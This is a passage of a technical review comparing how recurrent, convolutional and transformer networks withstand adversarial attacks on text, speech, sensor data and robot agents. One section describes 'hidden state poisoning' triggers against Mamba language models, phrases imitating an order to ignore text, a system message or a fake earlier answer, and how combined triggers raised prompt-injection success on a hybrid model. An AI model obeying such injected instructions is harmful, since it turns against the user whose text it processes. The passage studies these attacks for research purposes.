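Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for intrusion detection, partly because their CNN kept 95.5% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget. That figure is for FGSM, so it shouldn't be compared with the LSTM's 68.6%, which is for PGD. At that budget, the CNN leads by 10.5 points under FGSM and 16.8 under PGD. At the two larger budgets, the LSTM is slightly ahead under both attacks.

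Linear interpolation between the PGD results gives a rough estimate of the budget at which each network's accuracy falls to a given level. Accuracy falls to 75% at a budget of about 0.020 for the CNN and 0.008 for the LSTM, and to 50% at about 0.045 for the CNN and 0.048 for the LSTM. Whether the two networks fail at similar budgets therefore depends on how large a loss of accuracy counts as failure.

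The design of the two networks is a more serious problem. The LSTM receives all 30 numbers in a single time step. Its hidden and cell states start at zero, so the recurrent weights U and the forget gate multiply only zeros. The forget gate therefore can't affect the result, although Raj and colleagues suggest that it might filter out small perturbations as noise. Their CNN consists of six fully connected layers with ReLU and has no convolutional filters. It also uses batch normalisation, which the LSTM lacks. The experiment therefore compares two feed-forward networks, one with gates and one without, and gives no evidence about memory or convolution.

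The eye-state results also seem to favour the CNN, which lost 11 points under FGSM while the LSTM lost 23. But a plain recurrent network lost only 10 points, from 75% to 65%, so recurrence alone doesn't explain the LSTM's larger loss. Galib and Bashyal also tuned the attack budget separately for each model, between 0.1 and 0.3. An LSTM attacked at 0.3 would look more fragile than a CNN attacked at 0.1 even if the two were equally robust.

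The attacks fail a standard check, which is that iterative attacks should do more damage than single-step ones. Single-step FGSM did more damage than iterative PGD to five of the seven models, and BIM, also iterative, was the weakest attack on all seven. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM does poorly because it starts from the unchanged input, but that can't be the reason, because FGSM starts there too and did much better. More likely, the iterative attacks had smaller budgets or badly chosen steps, so a better attack might change the ranking.

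For the forecasting tasks, Galib and Bashyal measured the root mean squared error, which is larger when forecasts are further from the true values. Under FGSM, the error on hurricane wind speeds rose from 0.21 to 0.30 for the LSTM and from 0.21 to 0.39 for the CNN. On electricity demand, it rose from 0.03 to 0.26 for the LSTM and from 0.02 to 0.24 for the CNN. On humidity, the two were almost equal. The results for temperature and ordinary wind speed are less trustworthy because four of the seven models, including the CNN, have identical errors in both tables, before the attack and under all three attacks. This may be a copying mistake.

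The earlier *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) used FGSM and BIM to attack a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU that forecast Google's share price and a household's power use. Galib and Bashyal summarise the result as showing that such models are vulnerable. This confirms that gradient attacks work on recurrent forecasters but does not show whether they are more or less vulnerable than CNNs.

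The text results are the most informative of the three sets. Jin and colleagues gave both networks the same pre-trained word embeddings and dropout rate. The CNN slides filters three to five words wide over the text, and the bidirectional LSTM processes it word by word. The attack reduced both to almost zero accuracy on four of the five datasets, so the share of words it had to change is a better measure than accuracy. On four datasets it had to change more words for the LSTM, at most about one and a half times as many. On full film reviews, which average 215 words, it changed roughly 11 words for the LSTM and 8 for the CNN. On fake news it changed slightly fewer for the LSTM.

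Jin and colleagues also checked whether people would still give the altered texts the same label. They showed judges 100 film-review sentences that the attack had changed to fool the LSTM, mixed with the originals. The judges' labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time, and the average grammar score fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. Most of the LSTM's errors on the altered sentences were therefore real errors, which is less certain for the earlier attacks that replaced words without regard to grammar or meaning.

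*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports similar results for two attacks that could replace at most 30% of the words in a text with synonyms. The attacks were PWWS, which is greedy, and GA, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best ones.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | CNN | LSTM |
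|---|---|---|
| News topics, PWWS | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| News topics, GA | 88.7% | 80.7% |
| Film-review sentences, PWWS | 93.5% | 95.2% |
| Film-review sentences, GA | 96.6% | 97.4% |

The LSTM was more robust than the convolutional network on news and slightly less robust on film reviews. On text, the two designs therefore fail at similar attack budgets, with small differences that favor one or the other depending on the dataset. For sensor readings and network traffic, the studies show that both can fail but not which is more robust.

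### What a fair comparison requires

A dispute about vision transformers shows how much unequal training can distort such comparisons. These networks cut an image into patches and compare the patches using attention, as a language Transformer compares tokens.

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) attacked publicly available models with 20-step PGD. At a budget of 0.3 brightness levels out of 255, a transformer misclassified 68.3% of the images and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, misclassified 86.3%. Both models were trained on the same photographs and had nearly the same clean accuracy on ImageNet, 76.7% and 76.1%. At a budget of 3 levels, the difference nearly disappeared, with error rates of 99.5% and 100%. Benz and colleagues concluded that transformers are more robust, but conceded that public models differ in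 too many other ways to isolate the effect of the architecture.

Their figures also include images that a network got wrong before any attack. At a budget of 0.1 levels, the attack raised the error rate of a large MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, from 20.0% to 41.1%, an increase of 21.1 points. It raised ResNet-50's from 7.0% to 35.8%, an increase of 28.8 points. ResNet-50 therefore has the lower error rate under attack, even though the attack added more errors to it.

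Benz and colleagues suggest that CNNs may be fragile partly because they reuse filters. They trained three small networks of similar size on just two images, one with a vertical stripe and one with a horizontal stripe. The change needed to fool the CNN had a Euclidean norm of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a transformer. The change for the CNN repeated stripes across the whole image, since a filter responds to a stripe wherever it appears. An LSTM reuses its weights at every step, so an attacker might repeat a pattern over time in the same way. However, two training images are very little evidence, and none of the networks was recurrent.

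Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected to two papers that had favoured transformers. (This is not the Bai who compared temporal convolutional networks with LSTMs.) Those papers had compared a CNN of about 25 million weights with a transformer of about 86 million, and at least one had also trained the two differently. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with a transformer of about 22 million weights and the same clean accuracy, about 77%. They then changed one part of the CNN's design or training to see whether the robustness gap closed.

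| Accuracy under attack | Transformer | CNN | CNN after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, budget of 0.001 of the pixel range | 22.1% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary training, budget of 4 levels out of 255 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Trained on attacked images, 100-step PGD at 4 levels | 40.3% | 32.3% | 40.3%, with a smooth activation function |
| Ordinary training, patches of texture on up to 10% of the image | 47.7% | 19.7% | 52.4%, with more varied training images |

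The smooth activation function was GELU, which resembles ReLU without the sharp corner at zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to remove the transformer's lead among networks trained on attacked images. Against the texture patches, the CNN overtook the transformer when Bai and colleagues trained the CNN on more heavily altered pictures, including some with part of one photograph pasted into another.

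These results don't refute everything that Benz and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues showed that two hardened networks can be equally robust, but Benz and colleagues attacked ordinary ones. Among ordinary networks, the transformer still led by 4.3 points at the smallest budget when size and clean accuracy matched. The two networks also differed in optimiser, activation function and training images, so that lead doesn't prove an effect of architecture either.

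The activation function also matters for recurrent networks, because an LSTM's sigmoid and tanh are smooth. If an LSTM proved more robust than a CNN after both were trained on attacked inputs, the researcher would have to test a CNN with smooth activations before crediting the LSTM's memory or gates.

Giving both networks identical training settings isn't a solution, because the best settings differ. Bai and colleagues hardened the transformer with the CNN's usual training settings and its accuracy under PGD fell by 8.4 points. When they hardened the CNN with the transformer's optimiser, training collapsed. It is fairer to search equally hard for good settings for each design. A fair comparison of a recurrent and a convolutional network would therefore meet these conditions:

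- Both networks process the same sequences, with several time steps for the recurrent network and real filters for the convolutional one.
- They have similar sizes and similar clean accuracy, and the researcher scores the attacks only on inputs that both classified correctly beforehand.
- The attacker may make the same changes to both, at several budgets, because the order can change as the budget grows.
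- The researcher strengthens the attack on each network until it finds no more errors. The number of steps and their size may differ, but the budget may not.
- Random changes of the same size show how much of the damage comes from the attack and how much from noise.
- Several training runs of each design show whether the gap between designs is larger than the gap between copies of one design.

None of the three studies in the first table meets all of them. Jin and colleagues come closest, but their LSTM layer has about 420,000 weights and their CNN's filters have about 240,000. Their attack also stops as soon as the label changes. They tested replacing randomly chosen words, but only against BERT, a Transformer pre-trained on a large amount of text. On news topics, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 80.8% when the attack replaced random words, and to 12.5% when it replaced the most important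 ones.

### Failing on the same inputs

Yuan and colleagues tested transfer among 63 text classifiers, including one-directional and bidirectional LSTMs, CNNs and three members of the BERT family. They varied the depth, the word embeddings and the tokenisation (whether text is split into words, pieces of words or single characters). For each source model, they took 500 altered texts that had fooled it and ran them through every other model. The table shows the average share of these texts that the target model misclassified, for news texts altered by PWWS.

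| Made for | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | CNN | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts made for an LSTM fool a CNN about four fifths as often as they fool another LSTM, and the ratio is almost the same in the other direction. Ordinary errors can account for only part of this, because LSTMs and CNNs misclassify around 9% of such texts when they are unaltered. The table doesn't include a comparison with random synonyms, so it is hard to tell how many of the transferred errors depend on the attack and how many would result from any heavy rewording.

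Because each figure in the table averages over models that differ in several ways, Yuan and colleagues also changed one property at a time. They measured how far the transfer rate fell from its level between two copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights. With PWWS on news texts, changing the architecture lowered the rate by 19.7 points, the tokenisation by 28.6, the embeddings by 8.5 and the depth by 6.6. With the genetic algorithm, changing the architecture lowered it by only 1.8 points. Whether the same adversarial texts fool two networks thus depends more on how the networks receive the text than on whether they are recurrent or convolutional.

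Jin and colleagues found weaker transfer on full film reviews. Their LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% on the original reviews to 84.9% on reviews altered to fool the CNN, while the CNN's fell from 89.2% to 74.9% on reviews altered to fool the LSTM. The reviews altered to fool the LSTM may transfer better because the attack changed more words in them. Transfer may be weak overall because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, and Szegedy and colleagues also found that such minimal changes transferred poorly.

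Text altered to fool a third kind of network can also fool both of these. *LimeAttack* (2023) describes an attack on BERT that uses only the predicted labels. The film-review sentences it altered cut a CNN's accuracy from 80.7% to 58.5% and an LSTM's from 78.0% to 58.4%. The starting figures match those of Jin and colleagues with the two networks swapped, so one of the papers may have mislabelled them. Swapping the labels would not change the conclusion, because the final accuracies are nearly equal.

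Attackers can even choose word replacements without using a neural network. Yuan and colleagues counted how often each word in the training data appeared under each label, and looked for replacements that were less typical of the correct label and more typical of another. In negative film reviews, for example, replacing "toilet" with "bathroom" made a text look more positive, although neither word expresses an opinion. Replacing up to 30% of the words in a text this way fooled an LSTM on 45.1% of news texts and a CNN on 39.7%. On film-review sentences, it fooled the LSTM 87.3% of the time and the CNN 84.3%.

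This is good evidence that the two designs share some failures because they learn the same accidental patterns from the data, as Ilyas and colleagues argued for images. But some of the apparent errors may occur because the attack changed the text's meaning. For example, one of the rules that Yuan and colleagues later built from six trained networks replaces "average" with "mediocre", which makes a review more negative for a human reader too.

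Benz and colleagues found that image networks from different families share fewer failures. With pixel values changed by at most 16 levels out of 255, images altered to fool ResNet-50 also fooled a smaller ResNet 80.6% of the time, but a vision transformer only 17.7% of the time. Images altered to fool that transformer also fooled ResNet-50 31.7% of the time. The gap between LSTMs and CNNs on text is much narrower, but word replacements and pixel changes are too different for a direct comparison.

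Raj and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.01 to attack their "CNN", which kept 95.5% accuracy. The same changes reduced the accuracy of a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, from almost 100% to 26.8%. The attack did far more damage to the forest than to the network it was made for, which suggests that the forest is sensitive to tiny changes of any kind. Without the forest's accuracy under random changes of the same size, this apparently very strong transfer isn't good evidence that the two models share weaknesses.

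### Why speech attacks rarely transfer

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues changed a small recogniser one part at a time to find the cause of the low transfer that Abdullah's earlier survey had reported.

The recogniser had about 250,000 weights and identified the spoken numbers one to nine. It converted each one-second recording into frequency features, passed these through a convolutional layer and a plain recurrent layer, and output a character for every frame of sound. Abdullah and colleagues trained five copies with the same settings and random seed. They altered recordings until one copy output a chosen wrong number with more than 99% confidence, then tested the altered recordings on the other four. They counted a transfer as successful only if another copy output the same chosen number.

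| Recogniser | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Original design | 42% |
| Learned layers instead of fixed frequency features | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four numbers in a row instead of one | 4% |

When Abdullah and colleagues replaced the recurrent layer, they kept the number of weights roughly the same, and clean accuracy fell only from 95% to 94%. The increase from 42% to 88% is therefore good evidence that the recurrent layer hindered transfer in this recogniser. One possible reason is that a recurrent layer's output for a frame depends on all the earlier frames, so small differences between two copies can build up along the recording, whereas in the convolutional version each character depends only on nearby sound.

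But recurrence alone didn't stop attacks from transferring. The version that output one label for the whole recording still had its recurrent layer, and 99% of the attacks on it transferred. An LSTM that assigns one label to a sequence, as most of the classifiers in this comparison do, may therefore offer little protection against transferred attacks.

The steep drop for four numbers in a row is about what would happen if each number transferred independently. If each has a probability of 0.42, all four transfer with a probability of 0.42⁴, or 3%. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million, but it gives 15% with the convolutional layer's rate of 88%. This effect alone would therefore not stop every attack on a convolutional recogniser.

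However, when Abdullah and colleagues trained several full-size convolutional recognisers, without recurrent layers, on 1,000 hours of recorded speech, none of the adversarial recordings made for one worked on another. The larger networks, larger vocabulary and longer sentences were enough to prevent transfer without recurrence.

All these transfers were between copies of the same design, so they don't show how often a recording made for a recurrent recogniser would fool a convolutional one. The recurrent layer was a plain one. Abdullah and colleagues expect an LSTM or GRU to reduce transfer further because it has more weights, but they did not test this. They set no limit on the size of the changes, and they counted a transfer as successful only if the second copy output the chosen number. Any other wrong number counted as a failure, though it would still disrupt a real system.

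Low transfer of adversarial examples between models would protect a speech recogniser only from attackers who can't obtain its weights. It wouldn't have stopped Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, because they had full access to the model.

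## Attacks whose effect stays in the hidden state

A recurrent network can keep making errors after an attacker stops changing its input, because its hidden state still carries the effect of the earlier changes. In a linear recurrence, an error in the state fades at the same rate as any stored value. If that rate is a factor of 0.99 per step, the error takes 230 steps of unaltered input to fall to a tenth of its size. A nonlinear network may never recover. For example, the one-number network with U = 2 does not recover once its stored sign has flipped.

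An attacker can also erase what the network has stored. Unlike a Transformer, a recurrent network can't go back to the earlier text to recover it.

### Overwriting a single number

Write the update as hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + uₜ, where aₜ is the share of the old state that step t keeps and uₜ is what the new input adds. After six steps, the old value h₀ has the factor a₆a₅a₄a₃a₂a₁, and everything else comes from the six new inputs. If each of the six steps keeps 20%, the share of the old value that remains is

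0.2⁶ = 0.000064, or about 0.006%

Suppose each attacking step also adds 0.8. A state that started at 1 then ends at 1.00000, and one that started at −1 ends at 0.99987. Later layers would have to magnify the difference more than 15,000 times to restore it to its original size, and ordinary variation in the inputs that follow would mask it.

In Mamba, each entry of the state keeps a share e^(ΔₜA) of its old value at each step, and an attacker can influence this share because the step size Δₜ depends on the input. At a step size of 1.61, an entry with A = −1 keeps 20%. An entry with A = −0.1 keeps 85% at the same step size and still has 38% of its old value after six steps, so an attack erases some entries much faster than others.

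Le Mercier and colleagues prove a general version. If every attacking token keeps at most a share ρ of the state h, and the last token adds an amount of size m, what remains of the old state is smaller than that addition once the number of tokens L satisfies

L > ln(‖h‖ / m) / (−ln ρ)

If the old state is ten times as large as the addition, two tokens are enough when ρ = 0.2, but 22 are needed when ρ = 0.9. Ordinary text can also meet this condition, because Mamba shrinks its old state at every step. An attack has to shrink it unusually fast, and only an experiment can show whether that is possible in a real model.

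They tested this on Mamba's first layer. For each of the attack's six positions, they tried 1,000 random tokens and kept the one that brought the state after a text plus the attack closest to the state after the attack alone. The best of 100 runs reached a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means the two states point in exactly the same direction. The states still differed by about 8% of their length, so the text had not been erased as completely as the old value in the one-number example.

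### Hidden state poisoning in Mamba

Le Mercier and colleagues call such an attack hidden state poisoning, and the short phrase that causes it a trigger. Their benchmark, RoBench-25, tests whether a model can still answer questions about a text after it has read a trigger. It uses 120 abstracts of research papers from 2025, each with one question whose answer is "true" and one whose answer is "false". The prompt contains one abstract, then the trigger, then six unrelated abstracts and the questions. The score is

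max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The seven hand-written triggers imitate an order to ignore the text, a system message, or an answer that the model has supposedly already given. Writing them requires no access to the model.

| Model | Design | No trigger | Average over seven triggers | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.242 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
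| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, trained to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid, trained to follow instructions | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |

Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, but its accuracy fell only from about 62% to 55%, because the model was not much better than guessing before the attack. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. When Le Mercier and colleagues pooled prompts with and without extra safety instructions, five of the seven triggers lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and the other two lowered it by less than 2 points.

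It is harder to show that recurrence is the cause. Pythia is the closest match to Mamba, with the same size and training data, but it scored near chance even without a trigger, so its score had little room to fall. SmolLM3 scored well above chance without a trigger and almost as well with one, but unlike Mamba, it was trained to follow instructions. A model may also lose some information about a text before it starts to answer questions incorrectly. Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no open Mamba model of similar size trained to follow instructions, and they base their argument on the mechanism instead.

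Mamba's accuracy fell by 5.4 points after a fake answer claiming that the model had safely kept the text, and by 7.5 points after a near-identical answer claiming that it had deleted the text. The drop was therefore not simply the effect of an instruction to forget. But a reminder placed just before the questions, which named the abstract without repeating its content, raised the average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165, so some of the missing information was probably still in the state but unused.

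Overwriting the first layer was also not enough. Le Mercier and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find triggers that overwrote it more thoroughly, but most did less damage than the hand-written ones. They then looked at the middle layers and reported a correlation of −0.97 between a model's score and the size of layer 29's output just after the trigger.

Their published tables do not support that figure. The trigger with the largest output left the score unchanged at 0.275 when the prompt included the reminder, and including that trigger makes the correlation about −0.1. Replacing its score with zero returns the correlation to −0.97. A decoding fault described in the same paper would produce that zero, because it cut the first letter off each answer, so that "True" became "rue" and counted as wrong. A search for triggers that maximise the layer's output found one that lowered the score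 to 0.117, so the middle layers may still matter, but a large output there does not reliably predict a lower score.

### Hybrid models

Jamba withstood every hand-written trigger, but one optimised trigger reduced its score to zero. That trigger contained a special token that marks the end of a text, and it also reduced Pythia's score to zero, so Le Mercier and colleagues do not count this as a purely recurrent failure. Three Transformers trained to follow instructions withstood the same trigger. The experiment also needs to be repeated, because in the paper's longer list of triggers, the decoding fault gave Mamba a false zero when that token was used on its own.

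Better evidence comes from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text the model has been asked to process. The table shows how often the model carried out the hidden instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over three kinds of task.

| Model | Instruction alone | After a fake answer | After several triggers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
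| Llama-3.1-8B (Transformer) | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (Transformer) | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

The combined triggers helped the attacker most against Jamba, which fits the idea that they overwrite the hidden state in its recurrent layers. But the fake answer alone raised the success rate by about 46% for both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no recurrent state. The larger Llama's low figure in the last column comes from the command to ignore earlier instructions, which made it less likely to carry out the injected one. The experiment shows that triggers can make prompt injection more effective against a hybrid model, but it doesn't isolate the hidden state as the reason.

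Results for the newer Mamba-2 layers are also mixed, though the proof still applies to them. State entries in each group share a decay rate, so a single token can erase a whole group at once, but the attacker has to do this in many groups. Mamba-2 scored only 0.117 without a trigger, and some hand-written triggers raised that score. A search guided by another language model then tried 95 triggers, 37 of which reduced the score to zero. Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid with 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers, scored 0.892 without a trigger and at least 0.900 under six of the seven hand-written ones. The seventh lowered its score to 0.683. Le Mercier and colleagues have not yet run a targeted search against it.

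### Robots that carry a false picture forward

An abstract appears once in a prompt, but a robot's camera keeps sending new images, which could correct a false memory. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested how far such correction goes. They attacked agents that have a world model, a network that learns to predict how the agent's surroundings will change. At each step, these agents, all variants of a design called Dreamer, predict their next recurrent state from the last one, correct the prediction with the new image, and choose an action.

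The attacker had full access to the agent and used FGSM and 10-step PGD to alter the camera images. Each attack had one of five aims, such as making the agent's actions more random, lowering its estimate of future reward, or widening the gap between the predicted state and the corrected one. To study timing, the researchers used four simulated control tasks and perturbation budgets of up to 0.12 per pixel. Each score below is the reward averaged over the budgets, with a maximum of 1. The last two columns show averages over all five gradient attacks for the two agents named.

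| Images attacked | Random noise, four agents | Attack on predictions, four agents | All attacks, R2-Dreamer | All attacks, Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.890 | 0.553 | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half | 0.915 | 0.725 | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half | 0.931 | 0.804 | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Every 2nd | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every 4th | 0.955 | 0.940 | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every 6th | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.928 |

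Attacking the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking the second half, although both attacks changed the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early errors stay in the recurrent state and affect later decisions. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because an early attack can reduce reward in both halves of the episode and a late one only in the second. An early attack may also knock a robot over, and the robot would then have to get up even if the attack had not affected its memory. Resetting the recurrent state halfway through the episode, or attacking an agent without memory on the same schedule, would separate these causes.

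Attacking every other image still did substantial harm. Attacking every fourth image did little more harm than random noise, so three clean images in a row were nearly enough to prevent lasting damage on these tasks. Across 20 tasks and four agents, the two attacks aimed at the recurrent state or its predictions were the most damaging in only 8 of 80 cases, compared with 32 for attacks that lowered the estimate of future reward and 28 for those that made actions more random.

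The effect also depends on where the image enters the network. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) reports that attacks could corrupt the estimate of the current state in all four models it studied, but could distort the predicted changes in only three. In the fourth, r2Dreamer, the part that predicts changes does not receive the image directly.

### When history exposes a false observation

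Memory can also protect an agent. The 2020 paper *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* defined the setting in which researchers have studied this. At each step, an attacker shows the agent a false observation close to the true state but leaves the state unchanged. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, has to work from the false observation.

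Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells and the attacker may misreport its position by one cell. A report of 6 means that the robot is in cell 5, 6 or 7. A policy without memory can't narrow this down, but one that remembers earlier reports sometimes can. If those reports placed the robot in cell 3 or 4 and it has since moved one cell to the right, it must now be in cell 4 or 5, so only cell 5 fits the new report.

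Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, proved that when the attacker's strategy is fixed, the agent faces a standard problem of acting on incomplete information, for which the best policy generally depends on history. They illustrated this with a small grid containing a goal and several traps. An attacker who misreported the agent's position by one cell repeatedly drove a policy without memory into a trap. A policy with eight memory states earned an almost perfect reward against the same attacker. Neither policy used a neural network, so the first policy's weakness came from acting on a single observation.

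They then trained feed-forward networks and LSTMs to control four simulated robots from sensor readings. Some agents trained normally, and others trained against an attacker that was also learning. For each type, they trained 21 agents, chose the one with median robustness, and attacked it in six ways. The table gives the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging one.

| Robot and budget | Feed-forward, ordinary | LSTM, ordinary | Feed-forward, trained against attacker | LSTM, trained against attacker |
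|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,167 → 636 | 3,060 → 784 | 2,559 → 976 | 3,487 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 3,920 → 3,219 |
| Ant, 0.15 | 5,687 → −872 | 5,696 → −513 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,612 → 716 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 7,117 → −660 | 5,609 → −886 | 5,417 → 2,170 | 5,766 → 2,485 |

Among agents trained against an attacker, the LSTM earned more reward under attack on all four robots, though its lead on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between episodes and may be due to chance. With ordinary training, the LSTM had only a slight lead on three robots and did worse on HalfCheetah. An LSTM can store the history that would expose a false reading, but it seems to learn to use that history only if false readings occur in training.

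The HalfCheetah results also show how a weak attack can exaggerate the benefit of memory. Under the strongest attack from earlier work, the LSTM with ordinary training scored 2,899, compared with 489 for the feed-forward network. An attacker that learned by trial and error reduced both scores to below zero. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 such attackers for each agent and kept the most damaging one. They gave the attackers of LSTM agents a memory too.

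### False observations that fit together

Past observations can expose a false one only if they conflict with it. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called SHIFT that is designed to avoid such conflicts. An image generator takes the agent's recent observations and produces a plausible next image that should lead to a bad decision. One version removes a pedestrian from the view of an approaching car and leaves the rest of the scene in place. Another shows the car a complete imaginary journey in which it has already passed the crossing.

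Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT cut rewards by more than half in various environments and defeated every defence they tested, including ones that use past observations to reconstruct the true image. The attack isn't directly comparable with those on the four robots, because it doesn't tightly limit how much each pixel may change. It does show that an agent with a long history can still be fooled if the attacker controls that history.

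Theoretical work suggests a similar limit. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, argue that an agent can gain from using its history, but that the attacker will then change strategy to make the history less informative. They also prove that in some cases no single policy, even one with unlimited memory, is the best response to attack from every starting state. In the cell example, the robot could identify cell 5 only because it already had a good idea of where it had been. If it hadn't, an attacker could have reported every position one cell too far to the right, and the reports would have been fully consistent with one another.

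### When memory helps and when it harms

A calculation shows why the pattern of false readings matters so much. Suppose a network estimates a steady quantity by hₜ = 0.9 hₜ₋₁ + 0.1 xₜ, and an attacker shifts readings by ε. A network without memory would be wrong by ε at every attacked step and correct again as soon as the attack stopped.

| False readings | Error in the estimate with memory |
|---|---|
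| One step | 0.1ε at first, about half that after 7 more steps |
| Every step, alternating up and down | Settles at about 0.05ε |
| Six steps in the same direction | 0.47ε after the sixth |
| Every step in the same direction | Approaches ε |
| Six steps in the same direction that also cut the share kept to 20% | Almost ε after the sixth |

After a single false reading, the errors at all later steps add up to ε, the same total as without memory. Memory spreads the error over time, which helps a controller that can tolerate small errors but not a large one. Memory also suppresses readings that contradict each other, but it gives no lasting protection against readings that all err in the same direction. If the input also controls how much the network forgets, as in an LSTM or Mamba, an attacker may be able to remove the protection within a few steps.

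Memory should therefore help when the true state changes predictably, clean readings arrive often, and the network's training included false readings. It should harm when the network needs information it reads only once, since no later input can restore it. For example, a recurrent network that monitors a steady vibration gets fresh evidence at every step, but one that must carry a single early reading to the end of a long recording has no later input to restore that reading, like Mamba when it reads an abstract before the trigger.

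## Training for robustness and proving it

Builders usually respond to adversarial inputs by training the network on them. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst losses within the budget, not the average loss on clean inputs:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + z, y), where ‖z‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack. For each batch of examples, they run PGD against the current weights and then update the weights on the attacked examples. They have to rerun the attack each time because an input that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

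Adversarial training with 10 PGD steps takes 11 forward and backward passes per weight update instead of one. On a sequence of 1,000 time steps, an LSTM must compute 11,000 successive state updates in the forward passes alone. A parallel scan shortens each pass through a linear recurrence, but the 10 attack steps must still run one after another.

### Changing word vectors

An attack on text swaps whole words, and searching for the worst swap at every update would be very slow. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, changed the word vectors directly. They joined all the vectors of a text into one long list s and took a single step:

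r = −ε g / ‖g‖, with g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s)

The step has Euclidean length ε and points in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct label fastest. The vectors were also rescaled to a fixed average and spread, because otherwise the LSTM could have made any change of length ε insignificant by learning larger vectors.

A second version, virtual adversarial training, looks for the change that most alters the network's output probabilities and penalises the difference. It needs no labels, so the LSTM could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. On the IMDB reviews, it cut the error rate on clean test texts from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes helped less. When *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the comparison using the unlabelled texts for both methods, the error was 6.44% with random changes and 5.69% with virtual adversarial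 training.

These error rates were measured without an attack, and Miyato and colleagues say that they do not intend the method as a defence, since a slightly altered vector matches no word. The size of the budget supports this. Each word's vector has 256 numbers with a spread of about 1, so a typical vector has length 16, and swapping it for an unrelated word's vector moves it by about 23. The researchers found that a budget of 5 for the whole review worked well. A single swap of unrelated words is therefore several times larger than any perturbation used to train the LSTM, although swaps between close synonyms may fall within the budget.

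### How much accuracy comes back

Galib and Bashyal retrained their eye-state classifiers on a mix of clean and attacked recordings, training a separate network for each attack. The table gives accuracy (%) on attacked recordings before and after retraining.

| Network | Clean, before retraining | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82 | 59 → 81 | 72 → 82 | 62 → 65 |
| CNN | 77 | 66 → 78 | 74 → 77 | 65 → 67 |
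| Plain recurrent | 75 | 65 → 71 | 73 → 66 | 66 → 63 |

After retraining, the LSTM and the CNN both regained almost everything they had lost to FGSM. But Galib and Bashyal tested the retrained networks on recordings they had altered to fool the original ones. A real attacker would target the new weights. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened image network this way, they did far more damage than by reusing images made for an unhardened copy. The recovery therefore shows only that the retrained networks resist the old FGSM inputs, not that they are robust to new ones. Even on this easy test, retraining against PGD improved the LSTM by only 3 points and the CNN by 2, and it made the plain recurrent network worse.

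### Sequence squeezing and what the attacker knows

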